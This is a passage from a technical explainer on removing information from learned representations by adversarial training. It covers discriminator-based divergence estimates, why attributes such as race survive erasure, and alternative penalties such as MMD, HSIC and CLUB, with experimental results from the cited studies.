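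Suppose the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to one number in a "red breast" embedding is −0.4, so increasing that number would make the group easier to recognise. With $\lambda=0.3$, the reversal layer passes +0.12 to the encoder, which by itself would make the encoder decrease the number. If the task loss contributes −0.2, the total is −0.08 and the encoder still increases the number slightly. With $\lambda=1$, the total is +0.2 and the encoder decreases the number, even though this raises the task loss.

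The encoder can also raise the current discriminator's loss without reducing the JS. Suppose red-breasted birds score 0.95 in one species and 0.85 in the other, and the discriminator has learned to separate them at 0.9. If the encoder swaps the two scores, the discriminator misclassifies every bird and its loss rises far above $\log 2$, but the JS is still 1 bit. The discriminator needs further training to show that nothing has improved, so it has to keep training as the encoder changes. Goodfellow and colleagues allow several discriminator updates for each generator update, but used only one in their experiments because it required the least computation.

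A discriminator that is too accurate causes the opposite problem. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) points out that once the discriminator separates the groups perfectly, its gradients may vanish, leaving the other network unable to improve. If the discriminator gives an embedding from group B a 0.001 probability of belonging to group A, the reversed gradient at the discriminator's final logit has a size of 0.001. Goodfellow and colleagues instead train the generator to maximise the log-probability of the wrong answer, which gives a gradient of 0.999 here. Ganin and colleagues note that the same technique would work for their method.

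However, an encoder trained with its own loss, rather than the negative of the discriminator's, can minimise a different divergence. *TEA* (2026) uses such a loss to erase a concept from a text-to-image model. It trains the text encoder to give prompts that mention the concept the same distribution of representations as a set of anchor prompts. With an optimal discriminator, the encoder's loss reduces to a Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of JS. Both divergences are zero only when the two distributions are equal.

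Proofs that training will reach that point hold only under restrictive conditions. Goodfellow and colleagues proved convergence when the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the generator's distribution can change freely. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that this proof does not cover real networks, because training adjusts their parameters rather than the distribution directly. Nowozin and colleagues proved that simultaneous updates converge, but only near a solution where the objective curves strongly upwards for one network and strongly downwards for the other.

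### Real pairs and shuffled pairs

The method so far needs two groups of inputs. When the goal is instead to make two learned variables independent of each other, such as the embeddings of "red breast" and "hooked beak", the discriminator learns to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. A real pair consists of the two embeddings of the same bird. Shuffling the beak embeddings within the batch usually gives each bird another bird's beak embedding, so the shuffled pairs approximate the product of the marginals. On average, one bird per batch keeps its own beak embedding regardless of batch size, so this matters only in very small batches.

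By the same derivation as before, the discriminator's lowest possible loss is $\log 2-I_{\mathrm{JS}}$, where $I_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is again the JS divergence between the joint and the product. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) uses this method to separate features useful for a task from features that represent noise. The encoder learns to make real and shuffled pairs indistinguishable, which in theory makes the two sets of features independent.

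In the earlier example, a bit agrees with the class 80% of the time, but only 50% of the time after shuffling. The best discriminator gives a pair that agrees a probability of $0.8/(0.8+0.5)\approx 0.62$ of being real, and a pair that disagrees a probability of $0.2/(0.2+0.5)\approx 0.29$. Its loss is 0.927 bits, so $I_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is $1-0.927=0.073$ bits, as before.

The discriminator can also estimate the mutual information, which Dorent and colleagues show equals the average of $\log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*}$ over real pairs. In the example, this average is $0.8\log_2 1.6+0.2\log_2 0.4\approx 0.278$ bits, the correct value. But with an imperfect discriminator the estimate can be too high or too low, and the discriminator needs retraining whenever the encoder changes.

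Shuffling can also test other kinds of independence. To test whether several embeddings are jointly independent, one shuffles each separately, as FactorVAE does for the parts of a learned representation. To test conditional independence, one can pair embeddings with species labels and shuffle the labels only among birds with the same concept value. A discriminator that also receives the concept value then cannot use the legitimate connection between red breasts and species to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, because that connection is the same in both.

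### A full case: aligning concepts across domains

Xu and colleagues use a discriminator to align concept embeddings between their source and target domains. They join all of a photograph's concept embeddings into one vector $v$. A label predictor uses $v$ to predict the target label, and a discriminator uses it to predict the domain. The encoder and label predictor minimise

$$\mathcal L_p+\lambda_c\,\mathcal L_c-\lambda_d\,\min(\mathcal L_d,\tau),$$

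where $\mathcal L_p$ is the loss for the target label, $\mathcal L_c$ the loss for the concepts and $\mathcal L_d$ the discriminator's loss. The first two use source images only, since the target domain has no labels. Training alternates between the discriminator, which minimises the full $\mathcal L_d$, and the rest of the network.

The threshold $\tau$ limits how far training pushes the encoder to align the domains. With an optimal discriminator, $\mathcal L_d=\log 2-\mathrm{JS}$, so the capped term is $\min(\log 2-\mathrm{JS},\,\tau)$. Once JS has fallen to $\log 2-\tau$, making the domains more similar no longer lowers the encoder's loss. Xu and colleagues state that JS equals $\log 2-\tau$ at the optimum, but any smaller value gives the same capped loss, so the threshold allows the domains to differ but doesn't force them to.

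They also show that the JS divergence between domains is no larger for the predicted concept probabilities than for the embeddings. The difference is $I(v;u\mid\hat c)$, the information about the domain $u$ that the embedding $v$ contains but the predicted concepts $\hat c$ do not. Two domains could therefore have identical concept predictions while their embeddings still identify the domain.

The reason for aligning the domains at all is a bound on the error in the target domain, which Xu and colleagues prove for tasks with two classes:

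$$\epsilon_T\;\le\;\epsilon_S^{c}+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\eta^c+R\;\mathbb E_S\big[\|\hat c-c\|_2\big].$$

Here $\epsilon_S^c$ is the error in the source domain when the embeddings use the true concepts. The divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is twice the largest difference between the domains in how often any two label predictors disagree. The last term is the error in the predicted concepts, multiplied by a constant $R$. The threshold allows a larger divergence, which is meant to reduce the concept error. The term $\eta^c$ is the lowest combined error that a single predictor could achieve in the two domains. Measuring it requires target labels, and an encoder that removes useful information along with the domain differences can increase it.

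Half of $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is at most the total variation between the embeddings it compares, so a small JS makes this term small. But the thresholds are sometimes loose. For one bird task, $\tau$ is 0.5. With natural logarithms, the standard choice in training software, this means training stops pushing the embeddings towards alignment once the JS falls to 0.28 bits. The total variation could then still be as high as 0.6, as it is for the bit with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the bound would guarantee very little.

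Xu and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks. In two bird tasks, the source images show land birds on land and water birds on water, and the target images reverse the backgrounds. One has two classes and the other has 200 species. A third bird task takes its source images from the original bird dataset. Three tasks transfer between collections of handwritten or printed digits, with 11 shape concepts such as "ring" and "line". The last three transfer between skin tones in medical photographs, with 48 concepts that dermatologists selected. The table gives the method's accuracy on the target label in the target domain, alongside the accuracy of the best competing methods with and without concepts.

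| Task | $\tau$ | JS at which the push stops | Xu and colleagues | Best other method with concepts | Best method without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 2 classes | 0.5 | 0.28 bits | 92.9% | 74.8% | 56.0% |
| Birds, 200 species | 0.7 | 0 | 75.9% | 63.9% | 79.9% |
| Birds, original photographs to reversed backgrounds | 0.7 | 0 | 74.7% | 66.5% | 79.5% |
| Digits, plain to coloured backgrounds | 0.6 | 0.13 bits | 95.2% | 50.8% | 66.0% |
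| Digits, house numbers to handwriting | 0.7 | 0 | 82.5% | 69.8% | 80.2% |
| Digits, between two handwriting collections | 0.6 | 0.13 bits | 96.0% | 73.7% | 95.0% |
| Skin, light to medium | 0.3 | 0.57 bits | 78.9% | 73.4% | 76.3% |
| Skin, medium to dark | 0.7 | 0 | 80.6% | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| Skin, medium to light | 0.7 | 0 | 76.5% | 72.6% | 75.0% |

The method beats every other concept-based model on all nine tasks. It also predicts the concepts better. On the skin images, its F1 score for concepts, which balances missed concepts against false alarms, is about 80, compared with 52 to 56 for the other models. Adding a concept layer to an existing domain-adaptation method averaged 63.7% on the bird tasks, below the 67.5% of a plain concept bottleneck model. The method's advantage over methods that do not use concepts is less consistent. It is very large on two tasks and small on five, but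 the best of those methods is four to five points more accurate on the two tasks with 200 species.

The threshold is 0.7 in five of the nine tasks, but an optimal discriminator's loss is at most $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ with natural logarithms. The threshold therefore permits no lasting difference between the domains in these tasks. It takes effect only when the discriminator does worse than a constant fifty-fifty guess, for example just after the encoder has swapped the two domains' embeddings.

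There is little evidence that relaxed alignment helps. Xu and colleagues plot the distributions of two concepts with and without the threshold, and those with it are closer to the true distributions. They infer that this improves classification, but report no accuracy for a model without the threshold. The two largest gains over methods without concepts, 37 points on the two-class bird task and 29 on the coloured digits, are on tasks where the threshold permits a real difference. But those tasks also differ from the others in their images, classes and concepts, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain is due to the threshold.

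## Why can information survive adversarial training?

An encoder may not have removed the information even when the discriminator's accuracy has fallen to chance. A new classifier, trained afterwards on the frozen embeddings, often recovers much of what the discriminator missed. This can happen because the discriminator is too weak, because it adapts too slowly, or because the encoder has changed the embeddings in ways that defeat only that discriminator. Information can also survive when the discriminator is too accurate, because the encoder then has no useful gradient.

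### What new classifiers recover

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict a tweet's sentiment, using its emojis as the label and deleting them from the text. They used gradient reversal to keep the tweeter's race, inferred from dialect, out of the representation. The two racial groups were equally common, so guessing would be right half the time. When the network was trained without a discriminator, a new classifier predicted race from the representation with 64.5% accuracy.

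With adversarial training, the discriminator's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there; it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. But a new classifier with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. By the bound given earlier, this accuracy implies a JS of at least 0.01 bits. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy was higher, at 59.7%.

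One possible explanation is overfitting, in which the encoder removes race from the training tweets but not from new ones. Elazar and Goldberg checked this by training new classifiers on 90% of the training tweets and testing them on the other 10%. These classifiers reached 62.2% accuracy, so information about race was still present in the tweets the discriminator had trained on.

Elazar and Goldberg also recovered gender (58.5%) and age (57.3%) from a network that predicts whether a tweet mentions another user, but those two results are less secure. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) tested such classifiers on new text. Gender accuracy was 52.6% on tweets by 100 other authors, not significantly above chance, and between 48% and 50% on blogs, reviews and other social media. Age accuracy was also close to 50%,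 except on blogs, where it was 55.1%. The classifiers had mostly learned correlations specific to the original sample. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race.

Research on rewriting text in a different style produced a much larger gap. Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, examined a model that is supposed to represent a sentence's content without its sentiment, so that a decoder can write the same content with another sentiment. They compared the discriminator's accuracy on the training text with that of a new, identical classifier on test text:

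| Penalty weight | Discriminator during training | New classifier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

Raising the adversarial penalty's weight from 0 to 0.1 cut the discriminator's accuracy by 32 points without making sentiment harder to recover. If both sentiments are equally common, the discriminator's 52.8% accuracy at a weight of 1 would be compatible with a JS divergence of only 0.002 bits, but the new classifier's 86.1% implies at least 0.42 bits. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that style transfer did not need a sentiment-free representation and left the adversarial penalty out of their model.

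In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) predicted the age of mice from gene activity. They used a discriminator to remove information about sex, tissue, sequencing platform and the study each sample came from. In every training step, they made five updates to the discriminator and two adversarial updates to the encoder. A logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about these attributes. Its accuracy generally declined as the penalty weight rose from 0 to 50, but not at every increase. The discriminator had several layers, whereas logistic regression is linear, so limited capacity is unlikely to explain the discriminator's failure.

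Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, compared adversarial training with other ways of removing demographic information, and none achieved exact independence. They measured how well the information could still be recovered using AUROC, which is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation. For a patient's sex in chest X-rays, AUROC was 0.98 after ordinary training and still about 0.6 after the most effective removal method they report.

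### Making information hard to find

A suboptimal discriminator underestimates the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence. The encoder's updates can lower this estimate by reducing the divergence itself, which removes information, or by widening the gap between the estimate and the true divergence, which only makes the discriminator less accurate. The loss depends only on the estimate, so both changes affect it in the same way.

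For example, suppose all red-breasted birds of one species score 0, while those of another species score −1 or 1 equally often. The scores do not overlap, so JS is 1 bit. But if the discriminator is a logistic regression on the score, it minimises its loss by assigning a probability of 0.5 to every bird, so the estimated JS is zero. A classifier that also receives the square of the score identifies the species every time.

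A larger discriminator would detect that arrangement, but the encoder could produce more intricate ones. If the third decimal of the score were always even for one species and odd for the other, JS would again be 1 bit, yet a neural network would have great difficulty learning this pattern. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports such a case. Networks with two hidden layers could not recover an unwanted attribute from one encoder's output, but a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which classifies each point mainly by the training points closest to it, recovered it with about 80% accuracy. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the networks recovered it about as accurately, so they had previously failed to learn how to extract information that was present.

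Esser, Haux and Ommer (2019), in *Unsupervised Robust Disentangling of Latent Characteristics for Image Synthesis*, trained an encoder that learned to exploit its discriminator. Their model represents a photograph by two vectors, one for pose and one for appearance, such as a person's clothing. A discriminator estimates the mutual information between the vectors from real and shuffled pairs. The encoder learned to produce vectors whose real and shuffled pairs this discriminator could not tell apart, although the pose vector still contained information about appearance. Esser et al. also trained a second discriminator with the same objective, without passing its gradients to the encoder, and it could still tell the pairs apart.

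An encoder can learn to fool the discriminator without removing the information from the embedding. Esser and colleagues call this overpowering, and compare it to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which tiny changes to a picture cause a wrong answer. The encoder receives the discriminator's gradients, which show which changes to the embedding will increase the discriminator's error.

### Lag and cycling

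In the tweet experiment, the new classifier and the discriminator had the same architecture and data. But the new classifier trained on fixed embeddings, whereas the discriminator's embeddings changed with every encoder update. A discriminator's decision boundary therefore always reflects a slightly earlier version of the embeddings.

Suppose the discriminator identifies the species from the first number in a "red breast" embedding. The encoder can move the difference between species from that number to the second. The discriminator's accuracy then falls until it learns to use the second number, but by then the encoder may have moved the difference again. The task loss encourages this whenever information about the species helps predict the target label.

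Rare features may survive for a similar reason. Elazar and Goldberg looked at tweets for which almost all of their new classifiers correctly identified the author's race. The words in these tweets were significantly rarer than those in tweets that the classifiers got right only half the time. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that such words appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to remove what they reveal about race.

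Lag can also lead to cycling, even in a very simple model. Let every bird of species B have the embedding 0 and every bird of species A the embedding $t$, which the encoder can change. The discriminator has one weight $w$ and gives an embedding $z$ a probability $\sigma(wz)$ of belonging to species A, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. With no task loss, a penalty weight of 1 and simultaneous gradient steps of size $\alpha$, the updates are

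$$w\leftarrow w+ct,\qquad t\leftarrow t-cw,\qquad c=\tfrac12\,\alpha\,\sigma(-wt).$$

The desired solution is $t=0$ and $w=0$, but each update multiplies $w^2+t^2$ by $1+c^2$, so the two networks move farther from it. If training starts at $t=1$ and $w=0$, the discriminator raises $w$ because the species differ, and the encoder then lowers $t$. By the time $t$ reaches 0, $w$ is at least 1, so the encoder overshoots and $t$ becomes negative. The discriminator must then reverse the sign of its weight, and the process repeats in the other direction. JS is 1 bit whenever $t$ is nonzero, so stopping training at an arbitrary moment almost always leaves the species perfectly distinguishable.

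Nowozin and colleagues' convergence proof does not cover this case, because the objective has no curvature in either $w$ or $t$ at the solution. Real networks have many more parameters and a task loss, so they may not circle this regularly, but unstable training is a known problem. Paul and colleagues used smaller step sizes for the adversarial updates than for age prediction, because large adversarial updates can make training oscillate. *BLIND* (2022), which describes another way to remove demographic bias from text classifiers, reports that an initial attempt at adversarial training was "highly unstable and impractical".

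### Protection against one kind of classifier

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) tested whether protection against one kind of classifier extends to others. It used vectors representing English words, each labelled as associated with men or with women. Before any treatment, every type of classifier tested recovered this label with more than 99% accuracy.

Ravfogel and colleagues' method uses kernels, functions that measure how similar two vectors are. A kernel implicitly maps the vectors to a new set of features, where a linear classifier can draw boundaries that are curved in the original space. For each kernel, they trained a classifier to predict gender from these features while the eraser removed the direction the classifier relied on. A neural network then converted the result back into ordinary word vectors.

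The method worked fairly well against a classifier with the same kernel and settings. Its accuracy at predicting gender averaged 59% for a polynomial kernel, 69% for a Gaussian kernel and 75% for a Laplace kernel. But after erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings recovered gender with 98% accuracy. A neural network with a single hidden layer reached 97% regardless of the kernel used for erasure. Combining several kernels for erasure did not help.

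Ravfogel and colleagues explain that changing the kernel, or even just its settings, gives a classifier different features. Removing the direction that separates the groups in one set of features may leave them separable in another. If the JS divergence between the groups' distributions had been zero, then by the data-processing inequality no classifier could have predicted the group from the vectors better than chance. The classifiers' accuracies were high, so the distributions must still have differed.

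Their experiment is more restrictive than adversarial training of a whole encoder, because the method edits existing vectors and removes only one direction in the kernel's feature space. The edits were also mild. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements of word similarity was 0.400 before erasure and 0.387 to 0.396 afterwards. An encoder trained from the start could remove more. But its discriminator can also compute only a limited set of functions, so its failure to recover the concept is little evidence that classifiers outside that set would fail too.

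### When the discriminator is too good

A stronger discriminator reduces these problems but can leave the encoder without a useful gradient. Suppose again that species B has the embedding 0 and species A the embedding $t$, but that the discriminator is the best possible. It assigns the correct species a probability of 1 whenever $t$ differs from 0. JS is therefore 1 bit at $t=10$, at $t=1$ and at $t=0.001$, and drops to zero only at $t=0$. Its derivative is zero whenever $t$ differs from 0, so it doesn't indicate which way the encoder should move $t$.

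The single-weight discriminator approaches this behaviour as $w$ grows. At $t=1$, the encoder's gradient has a magnitude of about 0.13 when $w=1$ but only 0.0002 when $w=10$. A nearly perfect discriminator therefore gives the encoder almost no gradient to follow. The gradient from a weak discriminator is larger but may lead to cycling.

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) analysed this failure in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. In a high-dimensional space, two distributions can occupy regions so thin that they barely overlap, even if the regions are close together. Concept embeddings can have the same problem because an ordinary encoder always maps a given photograph to the same point.

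The Wasserstein distance avoids it by taking into account how far apart the distributions are. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. For the two species this is simply $|t|$, whose gradient has a size of 1 and always directs the encoder towards $t=0$. Adding random noise to the embeddings also helps, because it makes the two distributions overlap. The table compares the measures, using normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1:

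| $t$ | JS | JS with noise | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.002 bits | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.16 bits | 1 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.49 bits | 2 |
| 10 | 1 bit | just under 1 bit | 10 |

### Remedies and their results

Elazar and Goldberg tried strengthening the discriminator by giving it more hidden units, increasing the penalty weight, or training several discriminators at once from different random starting points. The table shows how accurately a new classifier then recovered each attribute.

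| Discriminator | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| One, with 300 hidden units and a penalty weight of 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| One, with 8,000 hidden units | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
| One, with a penalty weight of 5 | Main task not learned | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Five | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No change eliminated the leakage, and only the five discriminators reduced it for all three attributes. They reduced leakage of race by just 1.2 points and lowered sentiment accuracy by 0.9 points. Leakage of race was slightly worse with two discriminators than with one, at 57.4%, and with ten the network could not learn to predict sentiment. The differences for gender and age are weaker evidence because of what Barrett and colleagues found about those attributes.

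When Elazar and Goldberg made race correlate with sentiment in the training data, strengthening the discriminator did not reliably reduce the recovery of race. One standard discriminator reduced it from 73.5% to 60.6%. Five reduced it by another two points, but two reduced it only to 70.8%.

One way to reduce lag is to train the discriminator more often than the encoder. Paul and colleagues did so and still found the attributes in the representation. Elazar and Goldberg tried training the discriminator alone for several passes before its gradients reached the encoder, and also resetting its weights at regular intervals. Neither change improved on their other methods.

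Noise can in theory help with both cycling and vanishing gradients. In the single-weight model, suppose we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each embedding before it reaches the discriminator. A large $w$ now increases the discriminator's loss even at $t=0$, which supplies the missing curvature. Near the solution, the updates spiral inwards for any step size $\alpha$ below 1.

But the noise also obscures small differences. With a standard deviation of 1, a separation of $t=0.1$ produces a JS of only 0.002 bits, so the penalty has almost no effect. If the final representation omits the noise, a new classifier can still identify the species every time. The closest test of this remedy in the tweet experiments was dropout, which randomly sets some of the numbers in a representation to zero. Elazar and Goldberg applied dropout to the encoded tweets and within the encoder, but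 it did not improve on their other methods.

A Wasserstein critic is a network that replaces the discriminator. It gives each embedding a score rather than a probability, and is trained to maximise the difference between the two groups' average scores. The critic's output must not change faster than the embedding, or the difference could grow without limit. In the example with two points, the critic can output the embedding, which gives a difference of $|t|$. Training the critic to its optimum therefore does not make the gradient vanish.

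Unlike JS, the Wasserstein distance depends on scale, so the encoder could lower the penalty by shrinking its embeddings unless the model fixes their scale. An imperfect critic also underestimates the distance, just as an imperfect discriminator underestimates JS. None of the recovery experiments described here used a Wasserstein critic, so they provide no evidence that using one leaves less information in the embeddings.

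Esser and colleagues had more success with their second discriminator, which they used to detect overpowering. If its estimate of the mutual information, $I_{T'}$, is well above the first discriminator's estimate, $I_T$, the encoder is probably exploiting the first. Training then increases the weight $\gamma$ of an additional penalty:

$$\gamma\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\gamma+l\,(I_{T'}-I_T-b)\},$$

where $l$ is a step size and $b$ a small constant that lowers $\gamma$ when the estimates agree. The additional penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that limits all the information in the pose vector, including information about the pose itself. It is therefore best to use no more of it than necessary.

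One test of the method generated pictures with one person's appearance and another's pose. A separate network for recognising people measured how well these pictures preserved the intended appearance. On fashion photographs, the model with only the first discriminator scored 37.4% when pose and appearance came from photographs of the same person, but 10.5% when they came from different people. With the second discriminator and the additional penalty, the scores were 52.9% and 47.1%. On a set of pedestrian photographs, the score for different people rose from 6.6% to 25.4%.

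The additional penalty did not make the poses less accurate. On the fashion photographs, the average error in the position of body parts was 6.8% of the image width with the penalty, compared with 7.4% for the first discriminator alone. These tests show that much less appearance information from the pose photograph affected the generated picture, but the pose vector may still have contained some, because the second discriminator can also miss information.

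## Do penalties without an adversary work better?

In experiments on text, penalties calculated directly from the embeddings often leave less information recoverable than a discriminator does. The advantage is largest when the encoder is a pretrained language model. Most of these penalties don't use a second network, which could lag behind the encoder or cycle with it. But their values depend on the choice of similarity measure, and a small value does not guarantee that little information remains.

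### What covariance misses

The simplest penalty of this kind uses covariance. Let $Z$ be a representation and $S$ the attribute to remove, coded as one or more numbers. The cross-covariance matrix

$$C_{zs}=\mathbb E\big[(Z-\mathbb E Z)(S-\mathbb E S)^\top\big]$$

has one entry for every pairing of a number in $Z$ with a number in $S$, and the penalty is the sum of the squared entries. For a yes-or-no attribute, it is zero exactly when both groups have the same average embedding. A linear classifier then does no better than a constant guess.

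But covariance responds only to linear relationships, so it misses the earlier example of a variable and its square. For any $U$ whose distribution is symmetric about zero, and $Z=U^2$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(U,Z)=\mathbb E[U^3]-\mathbb E[U]\,\mathbb E[U^2]=0,$$

because positive and negative values cancel in both $\mathbb E[U^3]$ and $\mathbb E[U]$. If $U$ is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, as before, the mutual information is still 0.918 bits, which is all the uncertainty in $Z$. An encoder under a covariance penalty can keep information in this form at no cost.

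Squaring $U$ first would reveal the dependence, since $\mathrm{Cov}(U^2,Z)$ is the variance of $Z$. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* presents kernel penalties as a generalisation of this step. They measure the covariance between functions of the two variables. With suitable kernels, the set of functions is rich enough that any dependence gives at least one pair a non-zero covariance.

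### MMD and HSIC

The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(z,z')=\exp(-\|z-z'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth $\sigma$. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within two groups with the average similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(p,q)=\mathbb E_{z,z'\sim p}\,k(z,z')+\mathbb E_{w,w'\sim q}\,k(w,w')-2\,\mathbb E_{z\sim p,\,w\sim q}\,k(z,w).$$

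Suppose again that one species always scores 0 and another scores −1 or 1 equally often. Their averages are equal, so the covariance between species and score is zero. With a Gaussian kernel and $\sigma=1$, the average similarity is 1 within the first species, 0.568 within the second and 0.607 between them, which gives a squared MMD of 0.355. MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

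MMD is also the largest difference between the groups' averages that any function in a certain set of smooth functions can produce. In that sense it still contains an adversary, but the formula gives the best adversary's result directly, so no adversary needs to be trained.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) applies the same idea to any two variables, including two embeddings. With a kernel $k$ for $Z$ and a kernel $l$ for $S$,

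$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,S)=\mathbb E[k(Z,Z')\,l(S,S')]+\mathbb E[k(Z,Z')]\,\mathbb E[l(S,S')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(Z,Z')\,l(S,S'')],$$

where one and two primes mark second and third inputs, drawn independently. It is positive when inputs with similar representations also tend to have similar attributes. From a batch of $n$ inputs, one fills an $n\times n$ table $K$ with the similarities of the representations and a table $L$ with those of the attributes, and computes

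$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac1{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH),\qquad H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

where $H$ subtracts the row and column averages. For $U$ equal to −1, 0 or 1 and $Z=U^2$, Gaussian kernels with a bandwidth of 1 give an HSIC of about 0.014. With plain products as kernels, HSIC reduces to the squared covariance and is zero.

For an attribute with two values, HSIC and MMD are almost the same penalty. If $l$ is 1 for two inputs in the same group and 0 otherwise, and one group contains a fraction $\pi$ of the data, then $\mathrm{HSIC}=2\pi^2(1-\pi)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$. The factor is 0.125 for two equal groups but only 0.016 when one group is a tenth of the data. HSIC therefore penalises a difference involving a rare group much less, unless training draws equal numbers from both groups.

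### CLUB, an upper bound with a second network

A discriminator estimates a lower bound, which can fall while the information stays. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed an upper bound on mutual information instead:

$$I_{\mathrm{CLUB}}(Z;S)=\mathbb E_{p(z,s)}[\log p(s\mid z)]-\mathbb E_{p(z)p(s)}[\log p(s\mid z)].$$

The first term of CLUB measures how well a representation predicts the attribute of its own photograph, and the second how well it predicts the attribute of a random photograph. Mutual information has the same first term but subtracts the average of $\log p(s)$ instead. Because the logarithm is concave, $\log p(s)$ is at least as large as the average of $\log p(s\mid z)$ over $z$. CLUB therefore subtracts no more than mutual information does and is always at least as large.

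When the concept bit matches the class 80% of the time, the first term of CLUB is −0.722 bits and the second is −1.322 bits. CLUB is therefore 0.6 bits, while the true mutual information is 0.278 bits. Driving CLUB to zero would remove all the dependence.

In practice $p(s\mid z)$ is unknown, so Cheng and colleagues approximate it with a second network, $q$. If $q$ is underconfident and outputs 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.175 bits, which is below the true value and so not an upper bound. If $q$ always outputs 0.5, the estimate is zero. Cheng and colleagues prove that the bound holds when the joint distribution implied by $q$ is at least as close, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the true joint distribution as to the product of the marginals. The underconfident network doesn't meet this condition, because its divergence is 0.132 bits for the true joint distribution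 and only 0.029 bits for the product. When the condition isn't met, the error is still smaller than the divergence between $q$ and the true conditional distribution, so a good $q$ gives a good estimate whether or not the condition is met.

But $q$ must keep up with the encoder. Cheng and colleagues alternate between fitting $q$ to the current representations and changing the encoder to lower the estimate. If the encoder reverses the meaning of the bit before $q$ adapts, the estimate drops to −0.6 bits while the mutual information stays at 0.278 bits. CLUB therefore has the same lag problem as adversarial training, even though $q$ is an ordinary predictor.

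In simulations with normally distributed vectors of 20 numbers, CLUB had the lowest mean squared error of the estimators that Cheng and colleagues compared. They also used it to separate the content of digit images from their domain. When the backgrounds changed from plain to coloured, classification accuracy was 93.7% with CLUB and 88.4% with a learned lower bound in the same framework. This is evidence that CLUB's upper bound helps classification, but accuracy does not measure how much domain information the content embeddings retained.

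### A direct comparison on tweets

In *Learning Disentangled Textual Representations via Statistical Measures of Similarity*, Colombo, Staerman and colleagues (2022) compared a discriminator and a learned mutual-information bound with five distances that need no extra network. They trained tweet classifiers while trying to remove the author's race from their representations, then trained a new classifier to recover it. The encoder was either a recurrent network trained from scratch or a fine-tuned version of BERT, an early pretrained language model.

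Besides MMD, the distances were the Wasserstein distance, the Sinkhorn divergence (a smoothed version of Wasserstein that is faster to compute), the Jeffrey divergence and the Fisher–Rao distance. Fisher–Rao is the length of the shortest path between two distributions within a family such as the normal distributions. Wasserstein, Jeffrey and Fisher–Rao were computed by treating each group's embeddings as normally distributed with uncorrelated components. The table shows the results for sentiment, where guessing would give about 50% in every column.

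| Penalty | Recurrent: sentiment | Recurrent: race | BERT: sentiment | BERT: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 68.7% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Discriminator | 71.9% | 56.1% | 74.9% | 72.3% |
| Learned mutual-information bound | 71.6% | 56.3% | 74.5% | 70.3% |
| Wasserstein | 69.3% | 50.0% | 72.3% | 54.2% |
| Jeffrey | 70.0% | 54.1% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Fisher–Rao | 57.6% | 52.0% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
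| MMD | 70.3% | 55.7% | 71.0% | 56.2% |
| Sinkhorn | 70.4% | 56.5% | 73.8% | 54.3% |

With the recurrent network, MMD and Sinkhorn left about as much information about race as the discriminator did, and they lowered sentiment accuracy slightly more. With BERT, the discriminator barely worked, whereas Sinkhorn lowered accuracy on race by 22 points and on sentiment by only 2.4. When the task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, race could still be predicted from BERT's representations with 75.3% accuracy using a discriminator, compared with 52.4% using MMD. MMD lowered accuracy on the task itself by 1.7 points.

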